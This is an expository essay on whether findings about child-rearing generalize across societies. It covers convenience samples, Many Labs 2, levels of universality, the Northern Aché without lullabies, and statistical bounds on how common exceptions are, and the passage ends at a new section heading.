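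He also argues that because time and money are limited, a team that repeats its experiment in another country may have to skip checking whether counting backwards is a good stand-in for other kinds of mental load. The worry is reasonable, since a result from twenty countries is of little use if the task doesn't measure what the researchers think it does.

Sherman points out that a convenience sample can reveal a moderator. In 1981 Chaiken and Baldwin induced students in Toronto to behave in either a pro-environmental or an anti-environmental way. Students with weak attitudes to the environment shifted them to match their behaviour, while students with firm attitudes did not. David Sears later used such findings to argue that research on students exaggerates how often people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, because students have unusually weak attitudes. But the Toronto study could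 reveal this moderator only because its sample included both kinds of student, and the same method can't reveal a moderator that hardly varies within the sample.

Two decades ago, when Sherman's laboratory was at Northwestern University, its pool of students was about two-thirds white. At the University of California, Davis, the pool is now 60% Asian and 15% white. Sherman writes that the team never worried about these numbers, and concedes that it may have missed some group differences it wasn't looking for.

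To avoid overclaiming, Sherman suggests researchers report only whether their data fit the theory. This helps less than it seems to, because the theory in his example still makes a general claim about what "people" do. Researchers test a theory about all people only weakly if they try it only where it has already succeeded. If the theory covers only some people, readers need to know which. Kroupin, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2025), in *Inconvenience and generalization in building a better psychology*, accept convenience samples but say researchers should state how far their findings generalize, even when generalizing was not their aim.

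The defence also covers less of developmental psychology than of the laboratory experiments Sherman has in mind. Studies of when children reach a milestone are descriptive, and an average age from one city describes children in that city. Forbes, Aneja and Guest argue in *The Myth of Normative Development* that such averages, taken mostly from white, middle-class children in a few countries, have become the norms by which people judge children elsewhere. Parents and health workers who use a milestone chart are applying research, and Sherman says applied research needs a representative sample.

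### Many Labs 2

The defenders of narrow samples also have some large-scale evidence. In Many Labs 2, published in 2018, Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychology studies with 15,305 participants in 36 countries. They found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 15 of the 28. Effect sizes differed little between more WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures. The results depended more on which effect a laboratory was testing than on where the laboratory was.

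This suggests that effects often differ little between groups, at least among the kind of people who took part. But the participants were more alike than you would expect from the number of countries they came from. Americans made up 39% of them, and Americans and people from other WEIRD countries together were the majority. Most participants came from university subject pools or from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A student in Lagos who takes part in such a study has had many years of school and is used to computers and tests, and people with more formal education tend to be culturally closer to Americans.

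The cultural comparison was also an afterthought. The team scored countries on the five traits in the WEIRD acronym, which its inventors meant as a rhetorical device rather than a scale. Having many participants makes an effect easier to detect, but detecting differences in that effect between societies also requires societies that differ. The 13 effects that failed to replicate provide little information about culture, because an effect that is absent everywhere can't vary from place to place.

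Many Labs 2 is good evidence that findings from American students often hold for students in other countries. It tested adults, mostly on brief tasks, so it provides much less evidence about whether years of a certain kind of upbringing affect children the same way everywhere.

### Saying whom a result is about

In 2017 Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a "constraints on generality" statement. In it, the researchers name the population they think their finding covers and explain why. They also say which features of the participants, materials and procedure they believe the result depends on. Anyone repeating the study then knows what to keep the same, and a failure outside the stated population doesn't count against the original claim. Some journals now require such statements.

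Singh and colleagues praise an example by Kosie and Lew-Williams, who studied how caregivers interact with infants. Kosie and Lew-Williams describe the families in their study as relatively well-off, predominantly white and English-speaking, and from the northeastern United States, and say that they do not intend to generalize broadly beyond this group. Their statement is clear about who took part, but it would have been more useful if they had also said which of those traits they expect to matter, because those are the ones another team would need to test.

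Sherman objects that a finding may fail to generalize in infinitely many ways, and that it is presumptuous to make researchers put differences between peoples at the top of the list. This is a good argument against listing everything that might matter, but researchers can still name the one or two moderators they have reason to suspect. The blog Replication Index raises a more worrying objection, that papers now end with a paragraph admitting that the sample was WEIRD and calling for research on other populations, and that this rarely changes how anyone interprets the findings. A required statement could easily become another such paragraph. In *Responsible Research is also concerned with generalizability*, Stengelin, Bohn and colleagues (2024) propose that universities give researchers credit for these statements when hiring and promoting, which would encourage researchers to write them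 but not necessarily to write them well.

The wording of the results probably matters more than the discussion, because many readers never get that far. In 2019 DeJesus and colleagues examined 1,149 psychology articles for generic statements, such as "children prefer familiar faces", which describe a whole category of people without qualification. In 89% of the articles, the title, highlights or abstract included at least one generic statement about the results. Articles with small samples were about as likely to include them as articles with large ones. In further experiments, readers judged findings in generic wording to be more important and more widely true than the same findings in more limited wording.

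Sherman admits to writing this way many times, and says that authors who do so don't mean to make a claim about all people. That may be true, but readers can judge what an author meant only from the sentence itself. "Five-year-olds in Ohio preferred familiar faces" is hardly longer than the generic "Five-year-olds prefer familiar faces."

There is less agreement about how prominently to mention where participants came from. Forbes and colleagues want authors always to state the country, even if it is often studied. Sherman would prefer to require a description of the sample only when its nature bears on the theory, partly because journals tend to demand such labels only from researchers outside the West. Requiring everyone to name the country would also remove that double standard, and it would preserve information that later researchers need. A moderator that nobody suspects today may turn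 out to matter in ten years, when it may be too late to find out who was in the study.

Better wording makes a claim more accurate but adds no information about other children. Doebel and Frank (2024), in *Broadening Convenience Samples to Advance Theoretical Progress and Avoid Bias*, look for affordable ways to get that information. They want to keep convenience samples, because inexpensive samples make research faster and allow more precise estimates. They also doubt that policies encouraging diverse samples will always produce the kind of diversity that improves a theory. For example, an American study that recruits families from more ethnic groups might still include only university-educated parents, even though parents' education might moderate the effect.

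They first suggest using theory and previously observed differences to choose which kinds of diversity matter for a particular study. A team studying bedtime reading might make sure to include large families, but not worry about whether they live in the mountains or on the coast. Their second suggestion is to test children online, which makes distant families as easy to reach as local ones if they have a good connection and a quiet room. Finally, they suggest that laboratories in different places each recruit whoever is convenient and combine the results, as the ManyBabies laboratories do, although the combined sample may still contain almost nobody from group B.

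## What it means to call a rearing condition universal

Recruiting more kinds of families helps only if researchers know which claim they are testing. "All children need affection" could mean that children in every society receive affection, that affection has the same effect on all of them, or that a child would not develop normally without it. Each claim needs different evidence, but people easily confuse them because they call all three "universal."

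### Levels of universality

In their 2005 article *Psychological Universals*, the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine sorted mental traits into four levels. A trait's level depends on whether people in every society have it, use it for the same purposes, and turn to it equally readily.

| Level | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility universal | Everyone has it, uses it for the same purposes and turns to it equally readily | Judging by eye which of two groups of objects is larger |
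| Functional universal | Everyone has it and uses it for the same purposes, but some turn to it more readily | Paying a price to punish someone who shares unfairly |
| Existential universal | Everyone has it, but people use it for different purposes | Working harder after a success |
| Nonuniversal | Some societies lack it | Doing sums on an imagined abacus |

The third example comes from experiments by Heine and colleagues. North American students kept at a task longer after doing well on an earlier one, while Japanese students kept at it longer after doing badly. Both success and failure can motivate either group, but their effects tend to differ between the groups.

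In the hidden-block task, Dutch and Haiǁom participants could both use the wider surroundings to find the block, but they differed in how readily they did so. Judging by these two societies, the geocentric strategy therefore passes the tests for a functional universal. The egocentric strategy is harder to classify, because the Haiǁom participants' low score on it could mean either that they lack the strategy or that it didn't occur to them.

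Other terms describe how many societies have a trait. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a trait an absolute universal if every human population has it, as with language and music, and a near-universal if most but not all do. It uses "statistical universal" only for traits whose frequency exceeds a threshold set in advance. The anthropologist Donald Brown used that term more loosely, for traits that turn up in unrelated societies more often than chance would explain, even if most societies lack them. One of his examples was the pupil of the eye, which many unrelated languages name after a small person, presumably because people see their own reflection in it.

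If–then universals apply only where some condition holds. The linguist Joseph Greenberg proposed in the 1960s that if a language has a dual, a special form for exactly two things, then it also has a plural. English has no dual, so it can't be an exception. Some findings about children may be unrecognized if–then universals. Stengelin warns that results may agree across different countries because those countries all have formal schooling, or all encourage children to attend to their own wishes and feelings. If schooling is the reason, the accurate claim would begin "if children go to school", and the finding might not hold for children who don't.

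### One capacity, different behaviour

People with the same psychological capacity may behave differently because they live in different environments. Biologists call the range of traits that one genotype can produce across environments its reaction norm. It can be written as a function:

*trait = f(environment)*

Two societies can share the function *f*, which belongs to the genotype, and still differ in the trait because their environments differ. The encyclopedia's example is jealousy, whose severity varies a good deal between societies. Part of the variation seems to correlate with how much fathers invest in their children and how certain they can be that the children are theirs.

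A researcher who studies children in similar environments sees only a small part of how a trait varies with environment. If the trait does not vary within that narrow range, it will look fixed, even though it might vary across a wider one.

Kline, Shamsudheen and Broesch (2018), in *Variation is the universal*, describe two mistakes that follow from overlooking this. The first is to treat any difference between societies as proof that a trait is cultural and so not universal. Children learn different languages, but they may learn them by the same processes, such as statistical learning, in which they pick up which sounds tend to follow which. The second is to treat similarity as proof that a trait is innate. Human genes always act in an environment that includes culture, so children may turn out alike partly because their surroundings are alike.

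Reaction norms can explain too much, since anyone can draw a curve through differences they already know about. *Darwin in Mind* describes a related dispute over evolutionary psychologists' claim that the mind switches between ready-made strategies according to circumstances. Critics reply that experience reshapes the brain far more than this claim allows. A reaction norm doesn't settle the dispute, because it describes which traits go with which environments but not how the brain gets from environment to trait. A reaction norm becomes testable when researchers measure the environment in a new society and predict the trait before measuring it.

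### Four claims about upbringing

Norenzayan and Heine's levels don't transfer well to rearing conditions, because a lullaby is something another person does, not an ability that an infant has and uses for some purpose. The interesting questions are whether people do it everywhere and what difference it makes. Researchers can make four separate claims about such a condition.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
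|---|---|---|
| Presence | The condition exists in every society | A society without it |
| Same effect | The condition has the same effect wherever it exists | Two societies in which its effects differ |
| Necessity | Children cannot develop a given trait without the condition | A child who has the trait but never had the condition |
| Sufficiency | The condition, given ordinary human biology, is enough to produce the trait | A child with ordinary biology who had the condition but lacks the trait |

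A condition can be present everywhere without having the same effect everywhere. Children in every society overhear other people talking. American research suggests that children learn language mainly from speech addressed to them, but Singh and colleagues cite evidence that where children mostly overhear speech, they learn from that instead, with no sign that their language suffers. Among the Tsimané, a people of the Bolivian lowlands, adults seldom talk to small children directly. Scientific American reports that the children overhear about seven minutes of adult conversation an hour. If they learn more language from those minutes than a child in Boston would, overhearing speech has different effects in the two places.

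A condition's presence in every society also doesn't show that children need it. Every society has spoken language, yet deaf children with signing parents learn a language without hearing any speech. Researchers can tell that hearing speech isn't necessary only because some children don't hear it. If a condition were part of every childhood, nobody could compare children who had it with children who didn't. Suppose researchers visited fifty societies and found that caregivers carried every baby and that every baby learned to walk. They would expect the same result whether babies needed carrying in order to walk or carrying made no difference. Visiting another fifty societies would add evidence that carrying is universal, but not that it is necessary. Researchers could compare babies who are carried more with babies who are carried less, but that may be a poor guide to what happens when babies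 aren't carried at all. Most of the evidence on necessity therefore comes from children whose upbringing went badly wrong.

A condition can have the same effect wherever it occurs without being present in every society. The measles vaccine has much the same effect wherever children receive it, but for most of history no society had it. Having the same effect everywhere also doesn't make a condition necessary for that effect, because a child who has recovered from measles is immune without the vaccine.

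A rearing condition can be necessary for a skill without being present in every society or having the same effect everywhere. Children can't learn to read without seeing writing, but many societies have had no writing. A year of reading lessons also takes children further in Finnish, which has very regular spelling, than in English.

It is particularly hard to show that a rearing condition is sufficient for a trait, because the condition never occurs alone. Children with attentive parents usually also have food, company and people talking around them, so their good development doesn't show that attentive parenting would be enough on its own. The condition also has to produce the trait, not merely accompany it. Nearly all children who hear lullabies learn to walk, but this doesn't show that lullabies cause walking.

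### The Northern Aché

Until recently, singing to infants seemed to be present in every society. A large survey had found music in every society it covered, and infant care was one of its regular settings, according to Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is from a Land Without Lullabies*. In 2025 the anthropologists Manvir Singh and Kim Hill described an exception in *Current Biology*, the Northern Aché, an Indigenous people of eastern Paraguay who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering. (Manvir Singh is a different person from Leher Singh, whose team audited the journals.) HealthDay's *Researchers Say Dance and Lullabies Are Learned, Not Hardwired* (2025) gives the Northern Aché population as about 800.

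Hill spent more than 120 months living in Northern Aché communities between 1977 and 2020, according to Arizona State University's *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025). He learned the language, ate with the people he studied, and listened to their gossip and to their children crying. In that time, neither he nor the other researchers there saw anyone dance or sing to an infant. Nautilus gives the total as 3,000 nights, about eight years rather than ten, which is still far more time than most fieldworkers spend anywhere.

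The Northern Aché do sing. UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren’t Universal Human Behaviors* mentions church singing that missionaries introduced, but otherwise they sang alone. Men sang more than women, mostly about hunting and sometimes about current events or quarrels, while women sang mainly about loved ones who had died. Children sometimes imitated the adults' songs. Parents had to calm fussy babies, as parents do elsewhere, and did so with playful speech, funny faces, smiling, giggling and tickling.

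Singh and Hill think the Northern Aché once had dance and lullabies and lost them. The neighbouring Southern Aché dance together, and Nautilus reports genetic hints that the Northern Aché descend from farming communities whose other descendants have both practices. The Northern Aché had also lost farming, shamanism and the ability to make fire, so they kept a stick alight to preserve it. Singh and Hill attribute these losses to population bottlenecks, periods when a group shrinks so far that a practice can die out with the last people who know it.

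They also allow that dance and lullabies may have disappeared later, when the Northern Aché settled on reservations and gave up puberty ceremonies and hunting magic. The two explanations may overlap. Baker, Hill and colleagues (2015) write in *Microdemographic Determinants of Population Recovery among the Northern Aché* that the Indigenous peoples of tropical South America commonly went through a population crash and then a rapid recovery when they came under outside control and settled.

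The date of the loss doesn't affect the presence claim, since a society without lullabies is an exception however it came to be one. It matters more for Singh and Hill's larger conclusion, that people have to invent lullabies and pass them on, like fire-making, rather than produce them spontaneously, like smiles. A loss centuries ago would be strong evidence for this, because many generations of parents who could sing and had crying babies would have failed to reinvent the lullaby. A loss on the reservations would be weaker evidence, because only a generation or two would have failed to.

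No published rebuttal seems to have appeared. After several thousand nights, it is less plausible that a visitor missed a mother humming quietly in the dark, and dancing is hard to miss. It may be too late to check. Singh and Hill note that missionaries have become more active there since Hill's fieldwork ended in 2020 and may have introduced both practices, so hearing a Northern Aché lullaby today would not show that Hill was wrong.

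The Northern Aché case refutes the claim that caregivers in every society sing to infants. Northern Aché babies calmed down without songs, and adults became singers although apparently nobody had sung to them in infancy, so being sung to isn't necessary for either outcome. The case doesn't refute the claim that lullabies have the same effect everywhere. Manvir Singh notes that lullabies have been shown to soothe infants, so Northern Aché parents would presumably find them useful. He also accepts that humans may have evolved to respond to lullabies, though he now thinks cultural transmission is much more important in sustaining the practice than he had supposed. A record of what adults do can't show whether being sung to helps infants in some less obvious way.

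### How broadly to describe the condition

The Northern Aché are an exception to "caregivers sing to infants" but not to "caregivers soothe infants", and to "people make fire" but not to "people use fire". A broader description always covers at least as many societies, because everyone who sings to calm a baby is soothing it. It is also less informative. Someone who learns that a people soothe their infants doesn't know whether to expect a song, a tickle or the loud yodelling and rhythmic pats on the back that *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* describes among the BaYaka of the Congo Basin.

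Even the broader claim needs careful wording, because not all caregivers soothe infants whenever they cry. Some Western parents deliberately leave babies to cry at bedtime so that they learn to fall asleep alone. "In every society, some caregivers sometimes soothe infants" is probably true but not very informative, since it is hard to imagine a society where it would be false. Researchers can defend almost any presence claim by describing the condition more vaguely after an exception turns up, so it is better to settle the description before looking for exceptions.

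A broader description makes claims of presence and necessity easier to satisfy, but claims of same effect and sufficiency harder. If children needed singing to develop some trait, they would also need soothing in this broad sense, because a child whom nobody soothed would have heard no soothing songs. Tickling and a slow lullaby may both stop a baby crying, but tickling probably leaves it livelier and the lullaby sleepier, so soothing is less likely than singing to have a single effect. And even if singing were enough to produce some trait, tickling might not be.

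An argument can therefore go wrong by changing its description of the rearing condition partway through. For instance, it might start from the claim that children everywhere need joint activity with other people and end with the advice to tutor them step by step.

"Singing to infants" is a fairly broad description. *Fathers' experiences singing to their infants* distinguishes lullabies, which calm an infant, from playsongs, which catch its attention. Middle-class Western parents sing more playsongs, while lullabies are more common where caregivers hold or carry infants a lot. Most studies have been of white, Western, middle-class mothers, so their findings may apply better to playsongs than to lullabies.

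Stating a universal as an if–then claim can preserve more of its content. In *Acoustic regularities in infant-directed speech and song across cultures*, Hilton, Moser and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,615 recordings of speech and song from 410 people in 21 societies. They found that vocalizations aimed at infants differed from those aimed at adults in similar ways across cultures. Moser told the Harvard Gazette (*People around world tend to talk to babies in higher voice*, 2022) that the team was not claiming that all societies sing or speak to infants in a special way, only that those who do tend to do it alike. The Northern Aché don't sing to infants, so they are not a counterexample to the claim about song. The claim still describes only a tendency, and Hilton and colleagues acknowledge reports that some cultures exaggerate the usual features of infant-directed speech less, or not at all.

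### Whether to look for universals at all

Kline and colleagues want developmental psychologists to stop asking whether a trait is universal or cultural, since human biology includes the capacity for culture, and to ask instead how much a trait's development varies and which features of the environment are responsible. Their example is a pair of studies by Broesch and Bryant in North America, Kenya, Fiji and Vanuatu. Parents in all these places changed their speech when they addressed infants. Mothers altered its pitch, as did fathers in rural Vanuatu, but North American fathers only slowed their speech. A researcher who asked only whether parents talk differently to infants would have answered yes and missed the difference between the fathers. That difference also shows that an exception can occur in the region psychologists study most.

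Patel and von Rueden (2021) make a similar demand of theories about the origins of music. Some theorists hold that music evolved because it bonds groups together or advertises their strength to outsiders, but in many small-scale societies people rarely or never make music together. Patel and von Rueden consider these theories incomplete until someone identifies the factors behind the variation. They later joined Hill and others in studying four Indigenous societies for *Why collective music-making is sometimes rare* (Shilton, Patel and colleagues, 2025).

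Asking how traits vary is more informative than sorting them into two categories, but it still requires general descriptions. Broesch and Bryant could compare fathers in Vanuatu and North America only because "speech to infants" describes something fathers do in both places.

Leher Singh and colleagues go further and doubt that anyone could ever gather enough evidence to establish "true universality". They point out that genes and environments interact even before birth, so a behaviour that newborns share may still depend on their surroundings. They also object that researchers have claimed universals after testing small samples in one Western and one non-Western setting. Yet the same article refers to "indisputable commonalities in human development that transcend space and time", which would be hard to know about if evidence could tell us nothing about universality.

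Researchers can't establish that a rearing condition is universal in the strictest sense, because nobody can observe every society that has existed or will exist. They can still put a limit on how common exceptions are likely to be, and that is enough for most purposes. A health agency deciding whether to recommend lullabies needs to know whether they work for the families it serves, even if some ancient society lacked them. This is closer to a claim that lullabies have the same effect across societies than to a claim that every society has them.

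There are also good reasons to keep looking for universals. A trait that appears in very different societies is a clue to capacities that humans share, although according to the encyclopedia it may have other explanations. Societies may have copied it from one another, as they did the keeping of dogs, or arrived separately at the same solution. Proposed universals that fail are informative too. Since Aristotle, Westerners had assumed that people everywhere find sights and sounds easiest to talk about and smells hardest, but a team tested 20 languages and found no single order.

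The discovery about the Northern Aché also depended on an earlier claim that was too broad. Manvir Singh's research had suggested that dance and lullabies were universal. Hill, who had by then known the Northern Aché for decades, contacted Singh and his co-authors about an apparent exception.

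## How many societies must be examined

Suppose researchers visit ten societies and find that caregivers carry their babies in every one. Other societies may still lack the practice, but researchers can calculate an upper bound on their share. If a share *p* of all societies lacks the practice, the probability that *n* societies picked independently at random all have it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound. If the true share were larger than this bound, a sample of *n* societies would contain no exceptions less than 5% of the time.

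*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Societies examined, all with the condition | Upper bound on the share without it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 186 | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1% |

If ten randomly chosen societies all have a practice, up to a quarter of the world's societies could plausibly still lack it. This upper limit falls quickly at first as more societies are examined, then slowly, and it never reaches zero. Even if one society in a hundred lacked the practice, 186 randomly chosen societies would all have it about 15% of the time.

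The same arithmetic applies to the claim that a condition has the same effect everywhere, but *n* is usually small because each society needs its own study, large enough to measure the effect. The formula also assumes that researchers draw societies at random, that the societies are independent, and that nobody overlooks an exception, and real studies don't fully meet any of these assumptions.

### Galton's problem

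In 1889 the English statistician Francis Galton objected to an early comparison of marriage customs around the world because peoples with the same custom might have taken it from a common source. They would then be "duplicate copies of the same original" (quoted in Bromham and Yaxley, 2023, *Neighbours and relatives*). Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

Societies that are far apart can still be alike because they share ancestors. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) gives the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which lie more than 1,500 kilometres apart but inherited similar languages and customs from one Polynesian population. Neighbours also borrow from each other and live in similar climates. Missions, schools and television add to the resemblance. If one mission taught the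 same way of settling infants in thirty villages, a psychologist who visited them all could wrongly count them as thirty independent cases.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for observations that come in clusters:

*effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Here *n* is the number of societies studied, *m* is the number in each region, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two societies from the same region. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than societies from different regions, and 1 if they are always alike. The other *m* − 1 societies in a region partly repeat each society's information, and the denominator measures how much less certain this makes an average over all the societies.

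If a sample of 60 societies has six from each of 10 regions, and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. The 60 societies then count as about 17 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from about 5% to 16%.

| ρ | Effective number of societies | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 22% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Adding more societies from the same regions hardly helps. If ρ is 0.5, 200 societies spread evenly across the ten regions would count as only about 19 independent ones, and adding more from those regions could never raise the figure above 20. A researcher with money for one more field trip would therefore learn more by going to a new region.

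These figures are rough, because the correction was derived for averages and only approximates the effect on a run without exceptions. It is also hard to choose ρ. If every society studied has the condition, researchers can't estimate from the data how strongly exceptions cluster, so they have to take a value from other traits. Claessens and colleagues found that geographic closeness and shared ancestry often explained more than half of the variation between nations in wealth and values. That makes 0.5 a plausible guess, but they did not study child-rearing, and exceptions may cluster much less when a practice dies out in one small group. The Northern Aché, for instance, had no dancing, although the neighbouring Southern Aché did.

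Many researchers don't correct for the non-independence of societies. Of the 100 highly cited cross-national articles that Claessens and colleagues reviewed, 42% of those on economic development and 8% of those on cultural values tried to control for it in at least one analysis. Some psychologists instead treat whole world regions as their units, which leaves only six to ten data points, according to *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress*. Even if all of these had the condition, the 95% upper bound on the share without it would be between 26% and 39%.

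### What linguists found when they counted

Linguists have records of far more societies than developmental psychologists do, so their work is a good test of how much can be concluded from the number of societies examined. In 2014 the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson asked how many languages a researcher would have to examine before concluding that a feature missing from all of them was impossible. They took 138 features from the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, drew samples of different sizes by computer, and calculated how often a sample would miss a feature that does occur in some language.

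Piantadosi and Gibson found that reducing the error rate to 5% took between about 250 and nearly 1,500 languages, depending on how they estimated the true distribution of features (result reproduced in Bickel's lecture slides, *Beyond universals*). As a rule of thumb, they suggest at least 500 independent languages, but they conclude that this many generally can't be found. Related languages such as Spanish and Italian don't count as two, and the World Atlas of Language Structures contains only 212 language families. Even these families are not fully independent, since neighbouring languages borrow from each other.

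Their requirement is much higher than 59 because they want to exclude rarer exceptions. Finding no exceptions in 59 languages makes it unlikely that more than 5% of languages are exceptions, but a sample of that size would miss a feature found in 1% of languages more than half the time. Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby (2020) likewise note that careful analyses of word order in noun phrases cover only about 700 languages, so any one order could be missing by chance.

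Claims that allow exceptions are easier to test. In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) examined 191 proposed if–then universals. When they treated every language as independent, 174 had statistical support, but only 89 did after they controlled for ancestry and geography. Ignoring Galton's problem therefore roughly doubled the number of apparent successes. Of the 89, 60 also passed a test of whether the two features tend to change together as languages evolve. Claims like Greenberg's, that a language with a dual also has a plural, did best, with 24 of 30 passing both tests.

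Linguists proposed many of the strongest universals in the 1960s and 1970s from small samples of mainly Eurasian languages. Verkerk and colleagues found that neither the original sample's size nor its geographical bias predicted whether a claim would hold up. This is encouraging for psychologists who have studied only a few societies, since narrow samples did not prevent linguists from finding sound generalizations. But linguists needed a much wider sample to identify which 60 of the 191 claims were well supported.

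### The standard ethnographic samples

Anthropologists have tried to reduce Galton's problem by choosing societies carefully. The best-known result is the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, 186 societies that Murdock and White (1969) selected for other researchers to use. They started with more than 1,250 societies, grouped those with very similar cultures, and sorted the groups into 200 provinces. They took one society from most provinces, usually the best described. They tied each to a place and date, such as the Trobriand Islanders in 1914 or the Romans in AD 110, so that nobody would combine customs from different centuries.

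Murdock and White preferred early dates to avoid European influence. For the same reason, they left out eight colonizing peoples, including the English, French, Germans and Dutch. The anthropologists' standard sample therefore omits several of the societies that psychologists study most.

They also tested how independent their 186 societies were. They arranged the societies in a chain, with each next to those it most resembled, and compared pairs at increasing distances. Overall resemblance fell to the level expected by chance only at about nine places apart, so a subsample free of shared history would contain about 20 societies. If all 20 showed a trait, the upper bound on the share of societies lacking it would be 14%, compared with 1.6% for 186 independent societies. The effective number of independent societies depends on the trait, though. Resemblance in how people got their food faded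 at four places, which would leave about 46 societies and an upper bound of 6%.

The Probability Sample File is a smaller collection, with one randomly selected culture from each of 60 areas. It belongs to a digital archive that holds over a million pages on more than 400 cultures, according to *Ethnoscientific expertise and knowledge specialisation in 55 traditional cultures*. Indexers have coded every paragraph by topic, so a researcher can find what ethnographers wrote on a subject without reading whole books.

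White (1990) points out in *Sampling and Samples* that neither collection is a true probability sample. Each has only one society from each area, so researchers can't calculate how much societies within an area differ, which they need to know to work out how uncertain an estimate is. White still prefers these collections to a simple random draw, which would include many similar societies from places such as Bantu-speaking Africa. Both collections also favour well-described societies. A people reduced to a few dozen survivors is more likely to have lost some of its customs and less likely to have a thorough ethnography, so the societies most likely to be exceptions to a proposed universal may be missing.

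### What old ethnographies record about children

Ethnographers wrote much more about ceremonies than about the daily care of infants. According to a codebook from SSRIC, a social science teaching group at California State University, the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample lacks data on ceremonies for children for 7 of its 186 societies and data on how much infants cried for 139. A claim about crying would therefore depend on 47 societies, for which the upper bound is about 6% even before any correction for Galton's problem.

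An ethnographer who didn't mention lullabies may have heard none, but he may also have found them too ordinary to write down, or missed them because he spent his evenings with the men. Old accounts are therefore better evidence that a practice existed than that it didn't, which makes exceptions easy to miss. If ethnographers recorded only half of all exceptions, the upper bound on how common exceptions are would double, from 1.6% to 3.2% for 186 societies.

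Some ethnographic accounts are reconstructions. According to *Pinpointing Sheets for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* (White, 1988), the entry for the Nama of southern Africa describes life in about 1860, but its main ethnographer worked about 45 years later and relied on informants. War reduced the group from about 2,500 people to 100. Survivors could describe ceremonies they remembered, but not how often their mothers had spoken to them when they were six months old. The main authority on the Thonga of Mozambique was a missionary who lived among them for nine or ten years. That was long enough to watch children grow up, though his presence may have changed what he saw.

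Researchers can rarely use even a detailed old ethnography to test whether a condition has the same effect everywhere. That test requires comparable measurements of children's development, and few early ethnographers tested children. Collections of these ethnographies are mainly useful for presence claims.

They also cover little of the past. Of the 186 dates, 143 fall between 1851 and 1950, and only two are BC. Most past societies left no description of how they raised children, and recent societies are not a random selection of them. Bickel makes a similar point about languages in a message to a linguists' mailing list (Bickel 2014, in *On Edge*). Human populations may have shrunk drastically tens of thousands of years ago, and nobody knows which kinds of language disappeared. The upper bound therefore applies only to the kinds of society that researchers could have sampled, not to every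 society that has ever existed.

### Choosing societies that differ

Researchers can learn more from a few societies by choosing ones that differ in ways that might affect the result. If babies in Amsterdam and a remote forager camp respond alike, the response probably does not require nurseries, manufactured toys or literate parents. Finding the same response in Amsterdam and Rotterdam would rule out hardly any explanations. Norenzayan and Heine's 2005 article on universals describes three designs that use this reasoning.

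In the two-culture design, researchers compare populations that differ as much as possible in language, schooling, wealth, family life and surroundings. It is the cheapest design, and agreement between such different groups is impressive, although by counting alone, two societies give an upper bound of 78% on the share of societies that could be exceptions. Agreement can still be misleading, because both groups may share an unnoticed condition, two differences may cancel out, or the task may be so easy that everyone passes. If the groups disagree, any of their many differences could be responsible.

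The three-culture design helps researchers work out which of two differences between societies explains a difference in children's performance. Suppose six-year-olds remember word lists well in society A, which has schools and small households, and badly in society B, which has neither. The researchers then look for a society C, with schools but large households. Schooling is the likelier explanation if children in C do as well as those in A, and household size is likelier if they do as badly as those in B. However, the researchers have to suspect the right factors beforehand, and society C will differ from the others in further ways. A suitable C may also be hard to find.

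A survey, which covers many societies, can show how widely a result varies and whether it changes steadily with something like years of schooling. It is also the only one of these designs that can lower the upper bound very far. But surveys are expensive, each site tends to get less attention, and measurement equivalence is harder to achieve across many languages and settings. A flaw in a shared test can also produce the same wrong answer at every site.

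Surveys rarely draw their societies at random. *The development of human social learning across seven societies*, from Haun's research programme, describes its societies as "opportunistically sampled". At each site, the team approached all available parents. This is a sensible way to run a difficult project, but readers should judge the result by how the societies differ and not only by how many there are. For a claim about upbringing, five societies with different kinds of family life may provide more information than students from 36 countries.

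### When one exception is enough

One society without lullabies is enough to refute the claim that every society has them, but no number of societies with lullabies can prove it, because a long run of them is also likely if exceptions are rare. This applies only to claims that allow no exceptions. If 185 of 186 societies have a practice, "nearly all societies have it" is still a good description.

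A reported exception counts against a universal only if the report is accurate. If ethnographers wrongly reported a practice as absent in one society out of a hundred, a search through 186 societies would turn up about two false exceptions, and a larger search would turn up more. Researchers should therefore examine a reported exception at least as closely as the confirmations.

For a counterexample to be sound, observers must have spent enough time in the situations where the practice would occur. A visitor who never entered a house at night can't establish that nobody sings at bedtime. Other people should be able to check the report through a second observer, recordings or a return visit. The dispute over Mead's work in Samoa has been so hard to settle because such checks are difficult there. The observers also have to define the practice the same way as the universal claim does.

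Bickel complains that linguists often redefine a universal to save it from an exception. Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no phrases nested inside other phrases. As Bickel describes it, critics kept nesting as a universal and proposed that Pirahã limits it to one level. Bickel asks why they did not accept that languages vary in this respect. Reanalysis can be justified, since the first description of a language can be wrong, but the critics need evidence for the new analysis beyond the fact that it preserves the universal.

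One child who develops normally without a condition can refute the claim that the condition is necessary, but it is usually hard to show that the child never had it. That requires a reliable account of the child's early years, and a few weeks with an attentive aunt might be enough to invalidate the counterexample.

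## What happened when findings about children were tested in other societies

When a replication in another society gets a different result from the original, the apparent exception to a universal may be mistaken. If the children there do worse, they may lack the ability, or they may have it but not show it on this test. Success is usually easier to interpret, because children who misunderstand a task seldom get it right by accident.

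### Measurement equivalence

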